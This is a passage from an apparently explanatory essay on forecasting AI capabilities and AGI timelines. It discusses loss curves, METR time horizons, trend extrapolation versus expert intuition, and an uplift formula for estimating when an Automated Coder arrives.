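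**Nobody knew which abilities would appear at which loss.** Don't Worry About the Vase reports that when OpenAI published its chart of pretraining loss, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the chart's vertical axis. Even Pachocki can't name the abilities he expects at a lower loss.

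One measure of AI ability can be a poor guide to another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecast that AI's time horizon would be about four times as long on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's usual tasks. It now appears to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. Even with an accurate forecast of METR's score, someone relying on the expected ratio would have badly underestimated how large a program AI could write.

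**Methods change.** A forecaster who in 2023 had known OpenAI's pretraining loss for every year up to 2025 would have predicted almost none of the progress, because nearly all of it came from reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models. Such a shift can upset a forecast within weeks. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the survey that Epoch AI analyzed began, and it rose to 24% when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. The next change of method might help a great deal, or the current method might stop working, and forecasters can't predict either from a graph of past scores.

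**The strongest models are not public.** Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Outside forecasters therefore extrapolate from systems that the companies have already surpassed. Redwood Research points out that it could also take longer to judge Anthropic's prediction from public evidence if the strongest systems stay inside the company. A model could have a new general ability for months before anyone outside knew to test it.

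AI forecasters face these difficulties too, because they need a definition of AGI and have no more past cases to learn from than people do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers do not yet know how quickly that skill declines on other kinds of question.

### Should we trust the trend instead?

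There is a good argument for ignoring experts' intuitions and extending the trend. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual superforecasters and experts nor the median of all participants beat a simple program that assumed current trends would continue. Todd would have made better forecasts by extending the faster trend instead of expecting a partial return to the slower one. The researchers who forecast a famous mathematical proof for 2054 were off by decades because their intuition about the difficulty of mathematics misled them.

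The tournament result is weaker support than it seems. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple programs did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Since 2022, AI has changed quickly, and developments that seemed unlikely have happened.

People who extend a trend also have to choose which one. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes extending the trend since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raising the forecast to 24 in case progress had sped up. Within two months, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low. Over a year, five hours grows to about 16 if the doubling time is seven months,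 and to 40 if it is four. METR's new estimate was too imprecise to show which doubling time was right, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The same choice changes the forecast date of AGI by years. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a steady trend would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and an accelerating one in one to two. Todd thought it was too early to tell which trend the data showed.

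Forecasters need a finishing line as well. For time horizons, the authors of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* say it is unclear what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They therefore prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor u by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u − 1 doubles every d months, the time until uplift reaches a target U is

t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

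Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The formula gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. But people disagree about the present uplift. METR measured at most 1.2 in one study, a figure it considered too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in a survey. With the same doubling time, an uplift of 1.2 gives spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

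This forecast is useful despite its range. Someone who feels that automated programming is decades away should explain which of the three numbers is wrong, and by how much. Kokotajlo was also encouraged that separate extrapolations of time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, although the same people chose the settings for all three and admitted they might have leaned toward their existing views.

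The argument for extrapolating trends is therefore strong for quantities that people have measured for years and that have a stated target. AGI has no such target, and the trends closest to it, in time horizons and uplift, measure models together with their harnesses. Even if the Automated Coder arrived on schedule, its arrival date would not show how much of its ability was in the model's weights.
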